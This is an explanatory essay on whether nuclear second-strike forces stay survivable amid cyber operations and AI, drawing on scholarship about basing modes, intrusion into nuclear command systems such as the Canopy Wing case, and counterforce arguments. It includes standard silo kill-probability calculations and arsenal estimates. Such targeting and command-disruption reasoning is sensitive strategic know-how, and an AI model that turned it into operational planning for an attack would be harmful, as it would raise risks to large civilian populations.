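# Cyber operations, AI and the secrecy of nuclear forces: can a second strike still be assured?

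## How nuclear forces stay hidden and why deterrence depends on it

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening a nuclear reply that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat fails if the attacker can destroy the other side's weapons before anyone fires them. Strategists therefore care less about how many weapons a state owns than about its second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 RAND Corporation paper by its analyst Albert Wohlstetter, is the classic statement of this idea. Wohlstetter complained that the debate of the day confused deterrence with matching the enemy's weapons, when deterrence depended on "a capability to strike second". In 1961 President Kennedy told Congress that enough American forces had to survive a first strike, get through the enemy's defences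 and inflict "unacceptable loss". The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) ranked this passage among the most authoritative statements of American policy.

Survivability is the ability of nuclear forces, and the means of commanding them, to remain usable after an attack. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce first strike that aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate seriously. Many counterforce attacks would not achieve this. Destroying half an enemy's missiles, for example, might reduce the damage from retaliation, but the enemy would still retaliate with the other half.

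Deterrence may require only a very small part of a nuclear force to survive a first strike. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that an American SSBN, a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles, has 20 missiles with four or five warheads each, or 80 to 100 warheads in total. Britain keeps a single boat at sea with about 40 warheads. President Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that "you only need about ten," according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

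Analysts have disagreed about how strong a retaliatory force must be to deter an attack. A 1959 commentary on Wohlstetter, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, held that a deterrent had to be "overwhelming", strong enough to take the first blow and still strike back decisively. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a volume from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, presents the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters a great deal, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening. The same volume distinguishes the capability to retaliate from the will to do it. A victim with ten warheads left, facing an attacker with hundreds in reserve, might hesitate, and an attacker might gamble on that.

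### Four ways of basing weapons

States protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, moving them, hiding them, spreading them out, building more of them, or planning to fire them early. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology is making hiding and hardening less effective. How much that matters depends on where a weapon is based.

**Silos.** A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground with a heavy lid and one missile inside. It cannot move, and its construction is easy to spot from above. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 320 new silos, spaced about three kilometres apart, in three Chinese desert fields. Concrete and steel protect the missile from anything but a close hit, and the wide spacing makes it hard for one warhead to destroy two silos. Having many silos also helps, because an attacker must use at least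 one warhead on each, including the empty ones if it cannot tell which they are.

The last protection for a silo is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. Kristensen and Korda report that the US Department of Defense thinks China's warning satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. To defeat a silo, an attacker must therefore know its exact coordinates and how much blast it can withstand, and must also prevent the defender from firing in time. Launch on warning also creates the risk that the defender will act on a false alarm.

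**Mobile launchers.** A mobile launcher, or TEL (transporter-erector-launcher), is a large vehicle that carries a missile, raises it and fires it. Russia and China rely on them. The United States does not, because voters would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The vehicles' home bases are known, and Kristensen and colleagues publish coordinates for those of the Chinese brigades. The launchers become safer once they leave base and crews hide them in tunnels, under bridges or under netting. An attacker needs to know where the vehicle will be when the warhead arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher can move 20 kilometres during the warhead's half-hour flight. Kristensen and colleagues judge, without giving a calculation, that the tunnels in China's mountains make it "impossible" even for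 a large nuclear power to stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles.

A nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) on patrol depends almost entirely on concealment. Winter-Levy gave three reasons why concealment works: the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, and modern boats make very little noise against a loud background. Searchers must rely mainly on low-frequency sound. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

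Submarines lose this protection in port. Kristensen and colleagues counted all six Chinese SSBNs in satellite images from 8 March 2026, four at the Longpo base on Hainan Island and two at a shipyard. China's boats are also noisy. By one estimate, the first of the current class was a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian or American ones. In a war, China would probably keep its boats in a "bastion", a stretch of nearby sea guarded by its own ships and aircraft. An attacker would then know roughly where to look, but searching there would be dangerous. It would also have to know how many boats were at sea, find every one and keep tracking them all.

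**Bombers** on a runway are the most vulnerable of the four. To protect them, crews can scatter to other airfields in a crisis or take off on warning, and commanders can call them back, unlike ballistic missiles. China has also dug tunnels beside its Neixiang air base that are wide enough for its nuclear bombers. An attacker must know which airfields hold the aircraft that day and how quickly they can take off.

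### What the attacker has to do

To destroy a weapon that moves or hides, an attacker must detect an object, identify it as a launcher and not a fuel truck or a dummy, locate it precisely enough to aim, track it until the attacking weapon arrives, strike it, and confirm the result. The owner needs to stop only one of these steps. A tunnel roof prevents detection, and a good decoy prevents correct identification. Jamming can interrupt tracking, after which even a precise location goes out of date. Winter-Levy mentioned an old-fashioned trick for protecting submarines, which is to play recordings of one through an underwater loudspeaker.

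Destroying an entire mobile missile force would require near-perfect success at every step. China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, according to Kristensen and Korda. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of success at each of the five steps up to and including the strike. The chance of destroying any one launcher is then 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent, and about 30 launchers survive on average. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require about 99.8 per cent success at every step. Even then, one or two launchers would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 132 would be only about 27 per cent.

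These percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that each launcher's escape is independent of the others. In practice, one broken code or penetrated network might expose a whole force at once, which is why cyber operations worry people who would otherwise trust the calculation. Jamming one of the attacker's satellites might also save a whole force.

An attacker must also confirm which targets it has destroyed, or it cannot tell which ones to hit again. Before the attack, a leader needs confidence that it will work. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, doubted that a president would accept without question an AI system's report that it had found every Chinese weapon.

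### Silencing the command system

An attacker might target launch orders instead of weapons, since a missile is useless if its crew never hears from its government. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors and networks that deliver warnings and launch orders. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argued in 1959 that the control system must itself survive the attack it is meant to deter, which requires protecting decision centres and the flow of information to and from them.

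Retaliation can require many messages, as in China's case. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, separate from its missiles, and only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, can order a launch. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert between routine readiness and the final order. Each stage needs a working communications link, which bombs, jamming or malicious code could cut.

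But cutting communications disables nuclear forces only temporarily. Engineers repair networks, backup radios come on, and a crew with an intact missile can still fire a week later. The attacker must therefore keep communications down or use the time to destroy the weapons. States can also give commanders launch authority in advance, but this increases the risk that someone fires without orders. Kristensen and colleagues presume that China is working to ensure both that orders reach its submarines and that crews cannot launch on their own.

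Missile defence would be used last, to stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. Interceptors that could not stop hundreds of warheads might stop ten. This is why other nuclear powers are interested in the Golden Dome, the expansion of American air and missile defences that President Trump announced in January 2025 (Perry World House, 2026).

### Which secrets matter, and for how long

Secrecy about nuclear forces covers several different things, and they age at very different speeds.

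Once a state's nuclear arsenal is known to exist, the state cannot make its existence secret again. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons, yet every published list includes them. Knowing the size of an arsenal is useful for a few years, but outsiders can get it badly wrong. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 2020 the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s. This uncertainty protects a small arsenal, because an attacker who has found 60 weapons cannot be sure there are no more.

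Information about the position of nuclear forces goes out of date fastest. Six hours after a sighting, a submarine moving at a slow 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 10,000 square kilometres, and after a day the area is about 155,000 square kilometres. A stolen launch code is useless as soon as its owner changes it. Knowledge of operating routines, such as patrol schedules, escort habits and the roads that mobile launchers usually take, stays useful until the routines change, which is often years.

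Knowledge of a weapon's design stays useful to an adversary for as long as the weapon is in service. The United States fielded part of its present Minuteman III missile force in 1979 and expects to keep the missile until at least 2050, so a flaw that a spy learned of in 1979 could still matter seventy years later. Knowledge of the layout of a base or tunnel complex also stays useful for decades, because the site cannot be moved.

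A single theft of documents therefore yields mostly long-lived secrets, but a disarming strike also requires the short-lived ones, for every weapon at the same moment. Long-lived secrets can help an attacker find the short-lived ones, because knowing a weapon's routine greatly reduces the area to search for its position.

### The arsenals in 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest awaited dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The table gives their estimates for the five largest stockpiles.

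| State | Stockpiled warheads | Deployed | Land-based missile launchers | SSBNs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324, silo and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400, all silo | 14 | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 34 | 775: 343 silo, 432 mobile | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | none | 4 | 50 fighter-bombers |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | none | 4 | none |

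India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. The Russian and American launcher counts cover only long-range forces, while the Chinese count includes about 300 launchers for a shorter-range missile that mostly carries conventional warheads.

Until recently the United States and Russia shared a good deal of information about their nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It lapsed on 5 February 2026, and its limits no longer bind either side. Russia promised to respect them for as long as the United States did, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). The American, Chinese and Russian presidents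 agreed in November to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but did not set out any steps towards limits.

The treaty's declarations were also a public source on the size of both forces, but they have ended. Other states are disclosing less too. Britain stopped publishing warhead numbers in 2021, and France announced in March 2026 that it would do the same while adding to its stockpile.

### Why the evidence is indirect

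No state has tried to disarm a nuclear power by force, so there is no real case to examine. Governments run tests and simulations but keep them classified. They also have reasons to mislead. A navy that had learned to follow enemy submarines would keep this secret, because the enemy would change its boats or routes if it found out. A state would also hide any weakness it found in the protection of its own forces.

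Officials seldom supply proof when they discuss nuclear forces. The US Department of Defense reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. Both could be right, because crews may have loaded the silos when no commercial satellite was overhead.

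Outsiders have to study hidden nuclear forces indirectly. Theorists reason about what a leader would do with partial knowledge. Modellers calculate how many silos and launchers an attack would destroy, though their results depend heavily on the accuracy and tracking they assume. Engineers work out the distance at which a sensor could detect a submarine. Researchers can also study past hunts for submarines and conventional missile launchers, but those hunters could tolerate misses that a nuclear attacker could not. Commercial satellite images show what amateurs and academics can find, usually at fixed sites, and spy cases, intrusions and leaks show which secrets have already been exposed. Auditors in a few countries publish weaknesses in command systems. In crisis games, players control imaginary arsenals that may not survive.

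Finally, governments reveal some of their fears by what they build, though they can have several motives for building a silo field. Kristensen and colleagues list national prestige as a motive for China's silos, alongside protection against a first strike.

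## Theory: when does lost secrecy weaken deterrence?

In 2017 Lieber and Press, political scientists at Georgetown University and Dartmouth College, described survivability as a contest between "hiders" and "seekers" and argued that computing had shifted it in the seekers' favour. On this view, a force that was safe in 1985 may be vulnerable now, even if the state that owns it has made no mistakes, because the other side's guidance and sensors have improved.

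The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a summary of the article by its own authors, argues that better accuracy has undercut hardening. It estimates that one submarine-launched American warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have made concealment harder, as have computers that process the results quickly enough for commanders to use them. Governments also gave up some of the safety of large numbers when they cut their arsenals after the Cold War.

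Lieber and Press conclude that an arms control treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons shortens the attacker's list of targets, while the conventional missiles, submarine-hunting forces and cyber tools that threaten those targets keep growing. They think the strongest states should still be able to protect their forces, but weaker states with small arsenals will struggle.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepted the trend but found some of the evidence on hidden forces weak. Because information about modern submarines is secret, Lieber and Press had to rely on American successes against Soviet boats, which show how vulnerable submarines were in the past. For mobile launchers, they mapped how much of North Korea's road network could be watched by sensors, but they concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over to countries as big as Russia or China.

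Ludvik also points out that it has always been doubtful whether small nuclear powers' forces would survive a first strike. Stronger enemies have considered disarming them, but none of those crises ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. So a force can lose much of its protection and still deter, depending on how the stronger side judges the remaining risk.

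### How sure an attacker has to be

The standard reply to Lieber and Press is that an attacker must be nearly certain of success, so doubt alone deters. Sam Winter-Levy made this case to 80,000 Hours, arguing that getting much better at tracking submarines isn't enough, because the attacker must destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos all at once and cannot test the plan beforehand.

A simple calculation shows why a leader would need to be nearly certain that a disarming strike would succeed. Suppose the leader is at peace and the strike has a probability p of success. Success would bring a gain G, and failure would bring a loss L. The strike is worth making only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, so p must exceed L/(L + G). If losing several cities is 99 times as bad as disarming the enemy is good, p must be above 99 per cent.

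That calculation compares the strike with peace, but in a severe crisis a leader may compare it with being struck first. Suppose the leader sees a 30 per cent chance that the enemy is about to launch everything, which would do 100 units of damage. Waiting would then lead to 30 units of damage on average. If striking first would destroy nine-tenths of the enemy's force, and damage is proportional to the number of warheads that arrive, retaliation would do about 10 units. The leader does better by attacking, even knowing that the attack will not disarm the enemy completely.

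The weak point is the assumption that damage is proportional to the size of the attacking force. If the surviving tenth of the enemy's force would hit the largest cities and do 80 units of damage, the leader should wait unless they put the chance of an enemy attack above 80 per cent.

Strategists have argued for decades about whether destroying most, but not all, of an adversary's nuclear weapons would achieve much. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remainder would still be devastating. American governments, however, have long favoured "damage limitation", on the ground that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Fetter and Glaser (2005) took a middle position in *Counterforce Revisited*. They thought that planning to limit damage might be worth its dangers against a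 small nuclear force, under a narrow set of conditions, but warned that relying on counterforce to support a more assertive foreign policy would make nuclear war more likely.

In peacetime, therefore, a leader would need near-certainty to launch a disarming strike, but a frightened leader might accept less. Lieber and Press worry most about the frightened leader. Ludvik quotes their view that the temptation to strike may be "powerful" if an adversary threatens to escalate during a conventional war.

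### What an average can hide

Estimates of survivability often give the average number of surviving weapons, which can be misleading. If an attack destroys each of 100 launchers with probability 0.95, independently of the others, five survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6 per cent. If the probability of destroying each launcher rises to 0.99, one survives on average and the chance that none does is 37 per cent, so even that attacker would probably face retaliation.

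Now suppose that all 100 launchers depend on one secret, such as a communications code or a dispersal plan. There is a 20 per cent chance that the attacker has stolen it and can destroy every launcher. Otherwise the attack destroys half of them. On average, 40 launchers now survive (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 50), eight times as many as in the force that left five. But the chance that none survive is 20 per cent, more than thirty times as high as for that force.

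The 20 per cent chance of success is the estimate of a defender who doesn't know whether the secret is safe. Few leaders would gamble on those odds, but the attacker may know whether the theft worked. An intelligence agency that could read the other side's movement orders could check them against satellite images for months. Its government could do nothing in the four cases out of five where the theft had failed, and in the remaining case its own estimate of success might be far above 20 per cent. When losses are independent, the attacker can't wait for better odds in this way, because nobody can check in advance which warheads will miss.

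The defender can reduce the danger by dividing the force. If 50 launchers are split into two groups with separate codes, and each code has a 20 per cent chance of being stolen, the average number of survivors is still 40, but the chance of losing all 50 falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. With three groups it is 0.8 per cent. This works only if the thefts are independent. One corrupt official with access to all three codes, or the same faulty chip in all three groups' radios, would bring the danger back.

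Several large nuclear powers already divide their forces in this way. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the United States spreads its weapons across silos, bombers and submarines, and that the weapons are not on a network that an intruder could enter. They think the systems that carry launch orders are a more likely target. Winter-Levy expects states to protect those systems with several networks that run on different software.

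### An advantage that its owner cannot reveal

In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016), Gartzke and Lindsay asked what happens in a crisis when one side has secretly broken into the other's NC3. They are generally sceptical about cyberwar, which they see as a useful addition to other kinds of power but a poor substitute for them. They make an exception for nuclear command.

Gartzke and Lindsay contrast missiles with cyber operations. A state can put its missiles on parade and lose very little, because knowing about a missile does not help an enemy much in stopping it. A cyber operation usually works only while the victim is unaware of the flaw it exploits. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws within weeks of its discovery. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem,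 because a threat detailed enough to be believed gives the victim enough information to defeat it, while a vague threat sounds like a bluff.

They combine this with a standard theory that wars happen because the two sides disagree about who would win. In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If both think the odds are even, each expects 40 from a war (50 − 10), so both prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Now one state secretly disables the other's forces and expects to win 95 times out of 100. It will accept nothing below 85 (95 − 10), while its unsuspecting opponent still holds out for 40. Together they want 125, but only 100 is available. If the opponent knew its forces were disabled, it would settle for very little, but it would also repair the damage.

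In a nuclear crisis, the state with the secret advantage sees no need to back down, and the other state keeps making threats it can no longer carry out. The table shows the outcomes Gartzke and Lindsay expect, depending on whether there has been a break-in and whether the target notices it.

| | No break-in | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence holds | Raised risk of war |
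| Target thinks it has found a break-in and cannot fix it | Rival can bluff; target may fire early | Rival can coerce for a while; target may fire early |
| Target thinks it has found a break-in and fixed it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

In this scheme, a break-in that the target discovers is less dangerous than one that succeeds undetected. A target that discovers the break-in may launch for fear of losing its weapons, but it may also compromise because it has learned that its position is weak. An unaware target has no reason to be careful. A state that wrongly believes an intruder is in its network may also make concessions or fire early, even though its forces are unimpaired.

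The most dangerous pairs of states are therefore unequal ones, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger side can probably break into the weaker side's systems and has good reason to do so in case deterrence fails, but breaking in makes that failure more likely. Two states with strong defences are safer because neither can count on its intrusions going undetected. Researchers have since tested parts of this argument with human players in crisis games.

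One reason to be cautious about the theory is that Gartzke and Lindsay make nuclear forces sound more open than they are, although they acknowledge that mobility makes forces harder to count. States advertise what their missiles can do but hide where the mobile ones are, so stolen location data could create the same gap in beliefs as malicious code.

The intruder may also be wrong about the advantage. Winter-Levy pointed out that nobody can test such malware on the real network, because a test might look like the start of an attack, and that a simulation is only as good as the intruder's knowledge of a very secret system. Lindsay (2019) wrote in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". These difficulties make a working attack less likely, but they don't remove the danger. If the malware fails, an attacker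 who trusted it will have stood firm in a crisis, or even launched a strike, against an enemy that correctly believed it could retaliate.

### Canopy Wing, and when states reveal what they can do

The best-known example is an alleged American programme of the early 1980s called Canopy Wing. What is known of it comes from classified documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, reportedly from a source inside NATO. According to Gartzke and Lindsay, the documents described ways to short-circuit Soviet communications with microscopic carbon fibres, to jam them just before an attack so that the Soviet Union could not respond, and to hit command bunkers with precision weapons. They also described using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Details remain sketchy, and the documents do not prove that any of this would have worked.

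Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone planned to use these methods alone, since the disruption would have been temporary. Soviet commanders, expecting an attack, would have rushed to ready their missiles and changed the systems the Americans had learned to disrupt, so the United States would have had only one opportunity. A government with such a capability has little reason to threaten others with it and strong reason to use it early or keep it secret.

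Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use Canopy Wing to explain when states keep a military capability secret. In their account, the decision depends on whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. Canopy Wing was hard to replace, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily once they knew of them. Green and Long think the Soviets may have done so for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Concealment was therefore the obvious choice, but it meant the programme could not deter anyone.

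By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The United States had other ways to gather similar intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were a powerful, slow-moving bureaucracy that would probably resist changing its radio procedures. Generalising from such cases, Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can respond.

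A state can also reveal what a capability does and lie about how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth was real while feeding them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. This weakens Gartzke and Lindsay's claim slightly, because it shows that a state can sometimes benefit politically from a secret without losing it. Such deception is harder with a cyber operation, because even a hint of a flaw gives the victim reason to look for it.

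Secrecy also has drawbacks for the side that keeps the secret. American officials restrict the most sensitive programmes to small groups, and Green and Long report that such weapons appear in classified war games as what one participant called "magic pixie dust". The players hear little more than that the capability exists and will work. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon nobody practises with is likely to perform worse than expected in battle. So a president might learn about a decisive cyber weapon during a crisis, from the few people with access to the programme, without any record of its use.

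If Green and Long are right, the public record is a skewed sample of what states can do. Governments reveal capabilities that they can replace or that the adversary can't easily counter, and they would hide the ones that most threaten a second strike. The absence of public evidence is therefore only weak evidence that such capabilities don't exist, though not every rumour of one is credible.

### Could a lead in AI permit a disarming strike?

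*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) gives the fullest recent argument for the claim in its title. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that an attacker must do: prevent launch on warning, destroy the submarines, destroy the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome the moral taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that all six are physically possible, but that doing them on the necessary scale has cost too much.

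The argument then depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio favours the attacker. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the ratio favours the defender. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, integration and paperwork in aerospace manufacturing and reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold.

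Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold reduction look demanding. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration for 21 to 22 per cent, and making and launching the product for the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated research and administration costs but left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, production costs would also have to fall by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that production includes much office work, and that some components are expensive mainly because of testing and development. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That may be right, but the interceptor in the example has become a hundred times cheaper, a much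 larger fall than Pimpale forecasts.

Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a counterforce strike would be easiest as a surprise attack in peacetime. Russia and China then keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from the attacker's submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders need at least fifteen to assess a warning and order a reply. Missile defence would intercept surviving missiles launched in retaliation, and Pimpale calls it "what makes the whole scheme viable".

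Missile defence works much better against a few surviving missiles than against many. Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. If five single-warhead missiles survived a first strike, the United States could fire eight interceptors at each. The chance of stopping all five would be about 99 per cent if each interceptor succeeded or failed independently. That assumption favours the defence, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may well fool all eight. If 50 missiles survived, at least six would meet no interceptor, and about 26 would get through on average.

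Pimpale's scenario also has a timing problem. The launchers are easiest to hit in peacetime, when a leader has the least reason to attack and needs the greatest certainty. A crisis gives the leader a reason to strike first, but the launchers then leave their garrisons and more submarines go to sea. Pimpale thinks that very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make an unprovoked attack more acceptable. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani give more weight to restraint, noting that the United States, when it alone had nuclear weapons, did not attack the Soviet Union.

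When Rodriguez interviewed them for 80,000 Hours in November 2025, seven months before Pimpale's article appeared, they already had an answer to much of it. Defenders adapt, and many of their remedies, such as netting, decoys and faster driving, are cheap and need no advanced AI. Defeating the command system might not prevent retaliation, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. Even after a sudden technical breakthrough, a government would need time to test the new system, change its plans and trust the result.

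The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, and accepts that very rapid progress could open dangerous "windows" of vulnerability. Pimpale accepts that defenders have countermeasures, and estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the necessary forces. They disagree about whether the defender could adapt in that time. Pimpale thinks a leader in AI would answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could produce the next one.

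Winter-Levy distinguishes between advances that rivals can see and advances that they can't. A state could secretly use AI to get more out of intelligence it already collects, but it could not hide a large missile defence system. Pimpale's plan includes roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and every other nuclear power would see them being launched. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as data centres, for example, but admits that espionage could expose this. The most decisive part of the plan would therefore give the target the longest warning. A secret improvement in tracking is harder to guard against, but on its own it would leave the attacker with no missile defence if a few weapons survived.

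### Deception and mistaken confidence

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI helps the side that hides as well as the side that searches, though much of this debate treats it as a tool for searching. In Lalwani's summary of the argument for 80,000 Hours, a state could use AI to optimise its deceptions and so offset its enemy's gains in awareness. An attacker could not be certain it had found every weapon unless it was also certain that no deception had fooled it.

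Deception can make launchers much harder to target, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an image classifier recognises 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags one ordinary truck in a thousand. In a region with 100 launchers and 100,000 trucks, it would flag 99 launchers and 100 trucks. If the defender added 500 decoys, each with an even chance of fooling the classifier, the attacker would have about 449 targets and would still have missed a launcher. Better AI would reduce the false alarms, but the defender can also use AI to design better decoys and can test them in private against its own classifiers. The attacker has to train its classifier on what the defender lets it see, which may include exercises staged to mislead it.

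The defender's advantage depends on knowing roughly how the attacker is searching. A decoy built to fool cameras might not fool a sensor that the defender does not know about. Geist also argues that parts of the search problem may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could solve them in a useful time, even with advanced AI. Winter-Levy was unsure about this claim. Intractable problems often have approximate solutions that are good enough for most purposes, but a strike that must find every launcher needs more than an approximation.

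Others think the searchers are already ahead. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writes that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and satellites, now makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently. Bracken compares this to the apps that American insurers use to track their customers' driving, down to the number of left turns. The comparison shows how much a computer can infer from routine behaviour, but drivers install the app in return for a discount, while a missile crew is trying not to be followed and can leave its phones behind.

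In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz is more doubtful about tracking and focuses mainly on what people believe about it. Horowitz suggests that people often expect too much of a new technology at first, trust it too little after some failures, and judge it more accurately with experience. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because a government that overrates its AI surveillance may take risks in a crisis that the system's real performance doesn't justify.

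Horowitz cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. The others missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The result counts against the assumption that leaders will naturally distrust an automated report that every launcher has been found, although a president deciding whether to start a nuclear war would presumably take more care than the participants did.

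Mistaken beliefs can do as much harm on the defending side. Horowitz expects that states confident in their second strike will avoid dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear forces, while states that feel vulnerable will find automation more tempting. Goldstein and Salib warn that a frightened government might delegate launch authority or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Both measures make an accidental launch more likely. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are visible has the same reasons to adopt them as one whose submarines really are visible.

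## Calculations: missile silos and mobile launchers

Outsiders can estimate how many silos and mobile launchers an attack would destroy because they roughly know the blast of a warhead, the accuracy of a missile and the speed of a launcher. The estimates for silos depend mostly on accuracy. Those for launchers also depend on how well the attacker can see them, which is much harder for outsiders to judge.

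### Hitting a silo

The standard silo calculation uses two distances. The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which a warhead's explosion still destroys the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) measures accuracy: half of all warheads land within this distance of the point they are aimed at. The probability that one warhead destroys the silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius is 150 metres, a warhead with a CEP of 300 metres has a 16 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and one with a CEP of 100 metres has a 79 per cent chance.

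Accuracy matters more than yield in this formula. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so doubling the radius takes eight times the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect on P as that eightfold increase.

Missiles also break down, so analysts multiply P by the missile's reliability. Lieber and Press (2017) did this for a silo that can withstand a blast pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, about 200 times atmospheric pressure. They found that a warhead on the best American land-based missile had a 54 per cent chance of destroying such a silo in 1985 and a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For submarine-launched warheads, the chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent.

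The formula reproduces the land-based figures. Analysts traditionally assume that 80 per cent of missiles work, and the 1985 missile had a reported CEP of 183 metres, so a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo implies a lethal radius of about 230 metres. With the same radius and the 2017 CEP of 120 metres, the chance is 74 per cent. The 2017 submarine warhead almost always destroyed the silo if its missile worked, so its 80 per cent chance essentially reflects the assumed reliability. The Belfer Center summary puts this figure at about 90 per cent, probably because Lieber and Press think that modern missiles are more than 90 per cent reliable.

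An attacker can compensate for breakdowns by aiming several warheads at each silo, but for decades the useful limit was about two. Warheads that arrive less than three to five seconds apart can destroy each other. Six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a cloud of dust forms over the target, and its particles can wreck any warhead that flies through it. The dust takes about 20 minutes to settle, so a third warhead would usually arrive too late.

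Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has largely solved this problem, which planners call fratricide. A missile that breaks down on the way raises no dust over the silo, and a hit destroys the silo. Only a near miss leaves the silo intact under dust that shields it from the next warhead, and near misses have become rare.

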